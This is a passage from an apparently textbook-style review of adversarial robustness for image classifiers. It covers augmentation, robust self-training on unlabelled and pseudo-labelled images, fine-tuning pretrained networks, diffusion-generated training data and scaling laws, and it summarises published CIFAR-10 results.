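On CIFAR-10, about 44% of test images are robust errors even with AROID. *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (Frosio and Kautz, 2023) provides evidence from MNIST, where errors can be much rarer. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, its system, A5, uses a "robustifier" network to alter each image before the attacker receives it, to make the image harder to attack. In the version relevant here, the robustifier and the classifier train together, using mathematical bounds that cover every permitted attack.

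Frosio and Kautz trained this version with and without augmentation (shifts of up to four pixels and rotations of up to ten degrees). The table shows three of their settings. Certified error is the share of test images for which the system cannot guarantee a correct answer under attack. Budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier's initial training used the same budget as the attack.

| Attacker's budget | Robustifier's budget | Certified error without augmentation | Certified error with augmentation |
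|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.94% | 0.88% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.70% | 1.68% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 7.78% | 11.72% |

In the first setting, augmentation reduced the number of uncertified test images from 194 to 88. It also reduced the number of images on which AutoAttack found errors from 130 to 68, so robustness to this attack improved as well as the guarantees.

The same pattern appears across the 40 settings in which the classifier had some robustness before joint training. In 27 of them, certified error without augmentation was below 3.5%, and augmentation lowered it in all but one. In another seven, certified error without augmentation was above 6%, and augmentation raised it in all seven. Two of those seven runs failed completely, with errors of 88.66%.

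Frosio and Kautz attribute the benefit of augmentation to reduced overfitting. Without augmentation, the training error kept falling while the validation error rose. Augmentation helped less, or not at all, when they trained the classifier or the robustifier alone, probably because the errors were larger and overfitting was less likely. This agrees with Li and Spratling's findings on hardness, since a network that already fits its training images poorly gains little from harder ones.

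However, the runs with augmentation used batches of 512 images and those without it used batches of 256, so batch size may account for some of the difference. The settings with few errors also tended to give the robustifier a large budget, which may make augmentation more useful regardless of how rare the errors are. Augmentation accompanied large reductions in rare errors on an easy task, but the results do not establish that the same would happen with ordinary adversarial training on photographs.

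### What transformed copies cannot supply

Augmentation can vary only what is already in the training images. It can shift, mirror or darken a photo of a frog, or hide one of the frog's legs, which helps with test images that differ from the training images in those ways. But it cannot turn a photo taken from above into one taken from below, or show a species that the dataset lacks.

In the earlier example with 100 kinds of failure, a sample of 50 failures included only about 40 kinds. Making 200 copies of each failure would give the network 10,000 training inputs, still covering the same 40 or so kinds. CutMix can put part of a frog next to part of a truck, but both parts come from existing pictures.

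Augmented copies also inherit wrong labels. If a frog is labelled as a ship, every copy repeats the mistake, although the variety may make it harder for the model to memorise. A strong transformation can create a labelling problem of its own, as when Cutout covers the only part of an image that identifies the object. The attack then weakens whatever evidence remains.

Even familiar kinds of variation in the training data do not always help under new conditions. Li and colleagues attacked test images that had first undergone 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur. AutoAugment's robust accuracy was 36.68%, almost the same as the baseline's 36.69%, although it had been 2.3 points ahead on normal test images. AROID kept a three-point advantage.

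Adding new images can improve robustness more than augmenting existing ones. Li and Spratling's best combination of augmentation, weight averaging and another regularisation method reached 58.16% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-34-10, while an earlier method with 500,000 extra images and only simple augmentation reached 59.53%.

Cubuk and colleagues expected augmentation to matter less as the training set grows, and in ordinary training it helped more with 4,000 CIFAR-10 images than with the full set. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in adversarial training. When they added 50 million generated images, AROID's advantage over simple cropping and flipping shrank to 0.17 points, because the extra images had already removed most of the robust overfitting.

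## Adding real images: unlabelled data and pretraining

New photographs can provide kinds of images that transformed copies of existing images cannot. They are cheap to collect from the web but expensive to label by hand. In 2019, four research groups independently studied whether adversarial training could use new images without human labels.

### Why stability needs no labels

Robust error can be no higher than clean error plus the share of predictions that an attacker can change:

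$$R_{\text{robust}} \le R_{\text{clean}} + P\big[F(x')\neq F(x)\ \text{for some } x' \text{ within the budget}\big]$$

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on this inequality. Only the first term requires labels, so the second, like the stability term in TRADES, can be measured on any suitable image. In the invented test set of 1,000 images, the terms are 12% and 25%. Their sum, 37%, exceeds the 30% robust error because the 70 images that are both wrong and unstable are counted twice.

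Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) note in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that instability causes most robust errors. It caused about three quarters of the robust errors in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

Stable predictions can still be wrong, so most of the methods below also use pseudo-labels, which are labels a trained model assigns to new images.

### Robust self-training

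Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call their method robust self-training. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled images. Theirs reached 96.0% clean accuracy.
2. Use this network to assign a pseudo-label to each new image.
3. Train a second network on both sets with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were true labels. Half of each batch comes from CIFAR-10, so the new images do not swamp the original ones.

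The first network has no resistance to attacks, but it doesn't need any because it labels only unattacked images. An ordinary network labels these images more accurately than a robust one.

### Why wrong pseudo-labels can average out

In Schmidt and colleagues' two-Gaussian model, a classifier needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples do not need true labels.

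Suppose the first classifier mislabels a share e of the new points. The second multiplies each point by its pseudo-label and averages the results. A correctly labelled point contributes the class centre θ* plus noise, and a mislabelled one contributes −θ* plus noise. The average is therefore:

$$w = (1-2e)\,\theta^{*} + \text{averaged noise}$$

Wrong labels shorten the useful part of w but do not change its direction, and a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction. Adding more points shrinks the noise. To make up for the wrong labels, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many points, which is 1.6 times as many if 10% of the labels are wrong and nine times as many if a third are. (The noise also influences which pseudo-label a point gets, so a small part of it never averages out. This part lies in a single direction and matters little when there are thousands.)

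In the earlier example with 3,072 dimensions, one labelled point gave 99.95% clean accuracy. Ten unlabelled points would then reduce robust error to about 0.2%, as ten labelled ones did.

Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result for a single labelled point. Zhai and colleagues instead found the direction in which the unlabelled points vary most. This is approximately the direction of the line through the two class centres, and one labelled point shows which end belongs to which class. Their proof needs on the order of d unlabelled points, while the other two need on the order of √d.

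Irrelevant points make the task harder because they add noise but no information about the classes. Carmon and colleagues showed that if only a fraction α of the new points is relevant, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α², so if half are relevant, the learner needs four times as many.

### Choosing 500,000 images

Carmon and colleagues took their new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose creators entered keywords into image search engines and shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection. Most of the other pictures show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the keywords don't reliably describe the pictures.

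To find suitable images, the researchers trained a network with 11 outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for everything else. For the last output, they used a million random pictures whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10 as training examples. The network distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other pictures with 93.8% accuracy. The researchers removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 test images from the collection, since training on those would have inflated the results. For each class, they chose the 50,000 remaining images that the network assigned to it most confidently.

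The researchers estimated that 90% to 95% of the selected images were relevant, though many of the supposed frogs and deer were something else.

In 2020, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images took it offline and asked researchers to delete their copies, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs.

### What the new images improved

The table shows Carmon and colleagues' results at 8/255, all with the same architecture. They tuned the PGD attack against their own method. The boundary errors are calculated from the two accuracies.

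| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES on CIFAR-10 only, stopped early | 84.5% | 54.1% | 30.4% |
| New images, stability term only | 83.2% | 56.5% | 26.7% |
| New images, robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% | 27.2% |
| New images, ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0% | 96.4% |

In the second row, the network learned to give stable predictions on the new images without pseudo-labels. This reduced boundary error as much as robust self-training did, so stability can be learned without labels. Pseudo-labels improved clean accuracy, which accounts for the whole six-point advantage of robust self-training. They also lowered the upper limit on robust inaccuracy from 15.5% to 10.3%, whereas the stability term alone raised it to 16.8%.

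The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Robust self-training was 8.4 points better than the matched network in the first row, 7.1 points better than the published TRADES network and 5.1 points better than the best earlier result, from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, its advantage over TRADES is about 6.5 points. Carmon and colleagues also tested a certified version that combines predictions on many noisy copies of an image. At 2/255, the new images raised its guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%, so the benefit does not depend on weak attacks.

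The new images also prevented robust overfitting. In the same setup but without new images or early stopping, AutoAugment gave 47.4% robust accuracy, no better than the 47.5% from cropping and flipping.

Adding more images brought diminishing returns, with 100,000 giving about half the benefit of 500,000. This trend is uncertain because the researchers did not retune training for each amount. Pseudo-labelling needed few human labels. A first network trained on 8,000 labelled images produced the pseudo-labels, and a network trained with them matched the robust accuracy of the published TRADES network, which had used all 50,000 labels. However, the network that selected the images had also trained on all 50,000 labels.

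### How close pseudo-labels come to true labels

SVHN, the set of house-number photographs, allows a direct comparison of pseudo-labels with true labels because its 531,000 extra training images are labelled. Carmon and colleagues hid these labels and trained on pseudo-labels, then repeated the training with the true ones. Uesato and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues ran similar tests by hiding most of the labels in a standard training set. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD attacks. The attacks and budgets differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable.

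| Study and labelled images | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With true labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, SVHN, 73,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Uesato, SVHN, 1,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Uesato, CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Zhai, CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 30.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% |
| Zhai, CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% |

In the first three rows, training with pseudo-labels came within two points of training with true labels. SVHN, in the first row, is an easy test of pseudo-labels because the extra images are easier than the test images, and only 1.6% of their pseudo-labels were wrong.

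The methods differ mainly in where the labels for new images come from. Uesato and colleagues combined fixed pseudo-labels, as in robust self-training, with a stability term that compares the network's outputs before and after an attack. Zhai and colleagues used the network's current prediction as the label at every training step. With 10,000 labelled images, this left clean accuracy almost unchanged (73.8% before, 73.4% after). The five-point gain in robust accuracy therefore came entirely from lower boundary error.

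Carmon and colleagues suggest that fixed pseudo-labels work better because an adversarially trained network never becomes as accurate on unattacked images as an ordinary one, so it learns from worse labels if it supplies its own during training.

### When extra images hurt

Uesato and colleagues also took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but selected them differently. They kept pictures whose search keywords matched a CIFAR-10 class and ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 lowered clean accuracy from 85.85% to 78.34% and robust accuracy from 53.35% to 48.99%. They attribute the drops to the larger set containing many more unsuitable images.

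Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000 images and saw a large gain. The network they used to select images had an output for pictures that belong to no CIFAR-10 class, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 network must assign every picture to one of the ten classes. This may explain the difference in results, although the training methods and networks also differed.

In another experiment, Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their selected set with random images. Adversarial training gained almost nothing from random images alone. It still improved noticeably when half of the selected images remained, and with 80% it did about as well as with the full set. Random images did more harm in the certified version, where keeping 20% or less of the selected images gave worse results than using no extra images.

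The gain that Uesato and colleagues measured over TRADES also depended on the attack. With 200,000 new images and a 34-layer network, the same depth as the TRADES one, the gain was 5.1 points under a 20-step attack but 0.8 points under a stronger attack called MultiTargeted. They found that networks of this depth underfitted the larger training set. Using a 106-layer network raised the gain under MultiTargeted to 3.7 points.

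### Are pseudo-labels the bottleneck?

Uesato and colleagues measured how many wrong pseudo-labels adversarial training can tolerate. They varied the number of images used to train the first network, so that between 7% and 48% of its labels were wrong. Robust accuracy barely changed with up to 23% of the labels wrong. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images. Ordinary training was much more sensitive, losing 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each percentage point increase in wrong labels.

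In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) were less optimistic. They started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and their first network labelled only about 73% of the rest correctly. Better labels improved both clean and robust accuracy.

To get better labels, they trained two networks together on the labelled and unlabelled images and penalised disagreement between them. If the networks became identical, they could no longer correct each other's mistakes, so each also trained on adversarial examples made to fool the other, which kept them different. This raised the share of correct pseudo-labels to 80–90%, depending on the number of unlabelled images.

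The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An error rate of 27% is just above the range in which Uesato and colleagues found little effect. Zhang, Han and colleagues also used small networks and evaluated them with short PGD attacks, so their results may not carry over to larger networks. Label quality is probably a smaller problem when all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are available, because the first network is then much more accurate.

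### Pseudo-labels and hard examples

An average error rate does not show which images have wrong labels. A trained network is most likely to mislabel rare or ambiguous images, and these are often the hard examples where more data would help most.

In the Gaussian model, correct labels outweigh wrong ones because all points in a class are of the same kind. A real network's mistakes can be concentrated in one kind of image. If the first network labels every frog seen from below as a bird, another 1,000 such photographs add 1,000 wrong labels and no correct ones. Adversarial training would then teach the second network to give this wrong answer for every perturbation within the budget, which increases robust inaccuracy.

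Uesato and colleagues describe how, with enough unlabelled images, training on fixed pseudo-labels tends to reproduce the first network's predictions, including the wrong ones, and make them stable. In Carmon and colleagues' experiment, the first network had a clean error of 4.0% and the second, robust network had 10.3%, so most of the second network's clean errors were not copied from the first. None of these experiments measured how many wrong predictions were stable.

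Selecting the images with the most confident predictions reduces the number of wrong labels but leaves out many hard images, so the new data consist mostly of images that an ordinary network already recognises easily. These images can still help, because an attack can often change the prediction on them, but they are less likely to include the rare kinds of image that the original dataset lacks.

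### Robustness without losing clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually raises clean error. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that this can happen even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists and every altered training example has the correct label.

They studied linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. When several sets of weights fit the training data exactly, the learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The example below uses their three-dimensional setup with illustrative numbers.

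The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. Ordinary training picks the weights (0, 0, 1). Suppose the training data also includes an altered version of the input, (1, 1, 0), which also has the answer 1. The first two weights must then add up to 1, and the smallest solution makes both 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1, but moves the second away from its true value of 0.

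If new inputs vary much more in the second direction, this makes predictions worse overall. With a variance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

We can estimate these variances from unlabelled inputs. Among the weights that fit both training points, robust self-training chooses those that change the ordinary model's predictions on unlabelled inputs the least. In the example, the first weight is about 0.91 and the second 0.09, and the error falls to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this setting robust self-training never has a higher standard error than ordinary training, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes a linear rule, answers without noise and unlimited unlabelled data.

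The results for neural networks were less complete. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255 under a 20-step attack. The self-trained networks used the same 500,000 images as Carmon and colleagues.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Self-training with PGD | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

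Self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training on labelled images alone, but clean accuracy remained at least 3.4 points below that of ordinary training. At smaller perturbation budgets, self-training with PGD had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training for every training-set size tested. Self-training also improved clean accuracy over ordinary training, from 94.6% to 95.8%, when the attacker rotated and shifted the image instead of changing its colours.

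### Starting from a pretrained network

Self-training requires new images of the same classes. When these are scarce, researchers can take a network pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on the small dataset of interest. The pretraining images can show entirely different classes, because the network reuses general features such as shapes and textures.

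Fine-tuning takes fewer passes through the data than training from scratch. However, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) notes that high robustness still requires adversarial fine-tuning, and that generating the attacks takes most of the training time. It found that attacks with a single gradient step, which had failed when Mądry and colleagues trained from scratch, were surprisingly stable and effective during fine-tuning.

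A pretrained network may also transfer poorly to the new task, which *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) calls suboptimal transfer. Trainers usually attack at the full budget from the first epoch, when the network has not yet learned the new classes and its pretrained features offer little resistance. To address this, the paper proposes epsilon-scheduling, which starts with a smaller budget and increases it during fine-tuning. For a target of 4/255, a trainer could begin without attacks and raise the budget gradually, so that the network adapts to the new task before it has to resist the full attack.

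The choice of pretrained network also matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks on six datasets. It fine-tuned them with attacks at 4/255 and also tested them on other kinds of attack and on common image damage. When all weights could change for 50 epochs, convolutional networks pretrained in the ordinary way on large labelled datasets often did best. With only five epochs, or when only the final layer could change, adversarially pretrained networks were clearly better. Adversarial pretraining therefore seems most useful when computing power for fine-tuning is limited.

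This comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining. Only five of the 40 networks were adversarially pretrained, all on the standard version of ImageNet, while some of the others had been trained on much larger datasets.

Fine-tuning can also use unlabelled images from the new task. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) transferred a classifier from labelled artworks to unlabelled clip art. Its method was more robust than the alternatives at every budget tested, but all the methods fell to nearly zero robust accuracy at large enough budgets.

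## Generated images and how robustness scales with data

Real photographs of the right classes are hard to find in large numbers, and the web collection used in the 2019 experiments is no longer available. Researchers can instead use a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training images. They can train it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images alone and then generate as many new images as they want.

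### Mixing generated and real images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, kept the steps of robust self-training but replaced the web photographs with pictures from a generative model, which they trained on the original training set. An ordinary classifier with 95.68% clean accuracy supplied the pseudo-labels. The robust network then trains on real and generated images together, and its loss is a weighted sum:

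$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta),\hat y)\Big]$$

Here ŷ is the pseudo-label, and α is the share of real images in each batch. With α = 0.3, a batch of 1,000 images contains 300 real images and 700 generated ones, and PGD perturbs all of them.

The most useful generators so far have been diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to photographs. To produce a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Some diffusion models also take a class as input, so a picture generated with the input "frog" can be labeled "frog" without a classifier.

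### How this can help without outside data

Adversarial training uses its photographs poorly, since it ends up memorising many of them. A generator can learn from the same photographs what each class looks like, and the pictures it produces can fill gaps between the originals. Any information these pictures contain about frogs, for example, was already in the photographs or built into the generator.

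Gowal and colleagues argued that added images should be varied and should complement the training set instead of duplicating it. They tested this with a very crude generator. For each class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, which looked like coloured blurs. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when these blurs made up a fifth of each batch, but fell when they made up more than half.

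They also proved that three conditions are enough for generated images to work as well as real ones, provided that the network has unlimited capacity:

- The pseudo-labelling classifier is right about every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an unrealistic picture that lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic one and gets a different label.
- The generator has some chance of producing every kind of realistic image.

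The generated images need not come in the right proportions, which helps explain why even blurry images can be useful. A network with limited capacity can't fit everything, so the generated images used to train it should also follow the true distribution closely.

Generated images can improve robustness even when many of their labels are wrong. When a classifier with only 74.47% accuracy labeled them, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% without generated images.

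Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 samples from each generator to see how the generators complement the training set. For each sample, they found the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the other samples. The table shows how often the closest match was a training or a test image, and the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million samples.

| Generator | FID | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Robust accuracy |
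|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution (blurs) | 117.62 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 11.97% | 12.14% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.97% | 14.81% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 58.17% |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.15 | 29.29% | 29.17% | 60.73% |

The diffusion images were as close to test images the generator was not trained on as to its training images, so they were not copies. By contrast, images blended with MixUp were closest to a training image 90% of the time and to a test image 4% of the time.

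FID, where lower is better, predicts most of the ranking of generative models by the robust accuracy their images give. But StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model, and its images gave robust accuracy 2.6 points lower, so FID doesn't measure everything that makes images useful for training.

### The first results

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, first reported the gain from 54.44% to 60.73%. Training on only the million diffusion images worked better than training on only the 50,000 real ones. Real photographs were still more useful. With 500,000 of them from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same network reached 63.05%.

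Combining diffusion images with CutMix and weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of a larger network, the WideResNet-70-16, to 64.20%. On the smaller network, adding CutMix to the diffusion images did not improve robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues then generated 100 million images and trained the larger network for 2,000 epochs, which gave 66.10%. At the time, this beat every RobustBench entry that had used extra photographs.

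### Better generators and longer training

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training method but used a newer diffusion model, EDM. Its images had an FID of 1.82, compared with 3.28 for the older diffusion images. With 50 million EDM images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy.

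Improving the generated images raised robust accuracy most when their quality was poor. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with EDM images made in five denoising steps, which had an FID of 35.54, reached 57.78% robust accuracy. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.48 and raised robust accuracy to 62.81%. Twenty steps gave the best FID and a robust accuracy of 63.35%, and further steps made both slightly worse.

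The effect of quantity is harder to isolate. For the WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, Huang and colleagues list 63.35% with one million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million, but the second network also trained for 2,400 epochs instead of 400. An epoch here always means 50,000 images, however large the generated set is. Experiments by Wang and colleagues help to separate the effects of more data and longer training.

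| Generated images | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 400 | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 400 | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 400 | 63.35% |
| 20 million | 400 | 64.27% |
| 50 million | 400 | 64.53% |
| 20 million | 800 | 65.66% |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 67.14% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% |

With training fixed at 400 epochs, going from one million images to 20 million added less than a point. This is partly because a network trained for 400 epochs processes only 20 million images, at most 16 million of them generated, so most of a 50-million set goes unused. The one-million set also had an advantage because Wang and colleagues filtered it but not the larger sets. They generated five million images and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier scored highest in each class.

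Most of the rise to 67.31% came with longer training, but longer training needs the extra images. Without generated images, doubling the number of epochs from 400 to 800 lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. After 800 epochs, one million images gave 63.96% and 20 million gave 65.66%. (The batch sizes differed, which accounts for a small part of the gap.)

Generated images removed robust overfitting, so the last checkpoint was as good as the best one. They also changed which errors remained. The best network without generated images had a clean error of 15.6% and a boundary error of 29.8%. With 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, these fell to 7.4% and 25.3%. Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from images the network had previously misclassified without any attack. The upper limit on robust inaccuracy fell by half, but Wang and colleagues did not measure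 how many of the remaining wrong predictions were stable.

Once a million generated images were available, conventional augmentation no longer helped. AutoAugment gave 62.86% and CutMix 62.81%, both about half a point below simple cropping and flipping. Five runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points, so the drop is probably real.

### Training with a diffusion model's internal features

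Besides generating images, a diffusion model can provide an additional training signal. It has to represent what an image shows in order to remove noise from it, and Huang and colleagues used these internal features in training.

For each training image, they add a little noise to the unattacked version, pass it through a fixed diffusion model and record the features from its middle layers. The classifier meanwhile processes the attacked version. A small additional network translates the classifier's features into the format of the diffusion features, and the loss rewards similarity between the two:

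$$L = L_{\text{adversarial}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(h_{\text{attacked}}),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}\big)$$

Here h is the features, g is the translating network, sim is cosine similarity, and λ is 1.2. The classifier therefore learns to represent an attacked image of a horse much as the diffusion model represents the original. This adds about 4% to the training time on CIFAR-10. It doesn't slow the classifier down after training, because only training requires the diffusion model.

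The table shows the results without and with this alignment. The boundary errors are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Network and generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, none | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% | 29.4% → 31.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% | 27.8% → 28.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% | 25.1% → 25.3% |
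| ViT-B/2, 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% | 23.0% → 23.1% |

The last row is a vision transformer, a larger and different type of network that processes an image as a set of small patches. In every row, robust accuracy rose because the network made fewer clean errors, while boundary error did not fall. Alignment seems to help the network recognise more images rather than resist attacks on images it already recognises.

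This kind of gain matters more at small perturbation budgets. When Huang and colleagues attacked the aligned vision transformer at 2/255, its robust error was 8.26%. More than half of that came from the 4.87% of test images it misclassified without an attack.

Two control experiments suggest that the way diffusion models learn matters. Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on noisy images and used its features as the target in place of diffusion features. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without alignment. On ImageNet, features from models trained by other methods (DINOv3, MAE and CLIP) made training collapse within a few epochs, while diffusion features raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42% at 4/255.

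Diffusion features are not robust enough to use on their own. Another team had reported 46.0% robust accuracy for a classifier built on fixed features of this kind, but the system added random noise to each input. An attack that averaged over this randomness reduced its robust accuracy to 17.3%.

The aligned transformer's 72.03% is still below the 73.71% of the top-ranked network, which comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' study of how to divide computing power between a larger network and more images.

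### A scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from the resources used. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used seven generator settings, which produced images with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. In nearly all cases, a network trained on each image only once.

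One of their formulas for the loss on attacked test images is:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. In this formula, α and ε are fitted constants, not the mixing share or the perturbation budget. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28.

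The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor on the loss that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. Worse images raise this floor and, because ζ is negative, also reduce how much loss additional data can remove. The formula predicted the loss well for two generator settings not used to fit it.

To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

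$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

This accuracy refers to a 40-step PGD attack and is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

With unlimited weights and images, the formula reduces to its floor, which gives a maximum robust accuracy of about 76% for images with an FID of 6.79, about 84% for images from the study's best generator, and about 90% for hypothetical images that match the real distribution exactly. Even unlimited images from the best generator would therefore leave robust accuracy about six percentage points below the 90% limit, and only better images could close that gap.

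### Dividing computing power between weights and images

One training run takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger network can process fewer images. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best way to use more computing power is to increase the network's size and the number of images at about the same rate. With 100 times the computing power, that means roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as many images.

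By this standard, the earlier 70.69% network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing power to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images, and reached 71.59%. The smaller network also takes less than a third of the computation to run.

Their best network, with 73.71% robust accuracy, has 366 million weights. They trained it on 500 million samples from 300 million distinct generated images, 100 million from each of three generators, and mixed in one real image for every seven generated ones. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%.

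### A worked example of diminishing returns

The following table applies the formula to a network with 366 million weights and images with an FID of 1.65, varying only the number of images.

| Training images | Loss from limited data | Total loss | Predicted robust accuracy | Gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.217 | 0.837 | 63.0% | – |
| 50 million | 0.128 | 0.748 | 69.7% | 6.7 points |
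| 500 million | 0.075 | 0.695 | 73.6% | 3.9 points |
| 5 billion | 0.044 | 0.664 | 76.0% | 2.3 points |
| 50 billion | 0.026 | 0.646 | 77.3% | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.620 | 79.3% | – |

Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the data term by 10^(−0.23), or 0.59, so each gain is about 59% of the previous one but requires ten times as much data. The prediction for 500 million images is close to the 73.71% that the network achieved.

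By this formula, going from 5 million to 50 million images removes robust errors on about 670 of the 10,000 test images, while going from 5 billion to 50 billion removes them on only about 140.

### The cost of reaching human accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy, which they put at about 90% on attacked images, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs, and about 700 million times the computation their best network required. The best split of this computation between network size and data would be roughly 3 trillion weights and 45 trillion training images.

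Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the data in three ways, and the forecasts differ well before 10³⁰ operations. For 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the predicted losses are 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79% on the straight line above. The most optimistic forecast comes from a simple power law with no floor on the loss.

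The law also describes only one family of networks and one training method. A better method could change the constants, so the estimate shows how much compute it would take to scale up the 2024 method, not the minimum needed for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will require more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

### Scaling real data without adversarial training

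More data improves robustness much less in networks that never train on attacked images, at least in one large comparison. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing image models, none adversarially trained, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion mostly real images.

Their attacks also differed in that the attacker had no access to the network or its gradients, and no perturbation budget limited the changes. The altered images had shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, pasted objects or common damage such as blur, and some were drawings or other artistic versions of an object. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of images that the network classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it.

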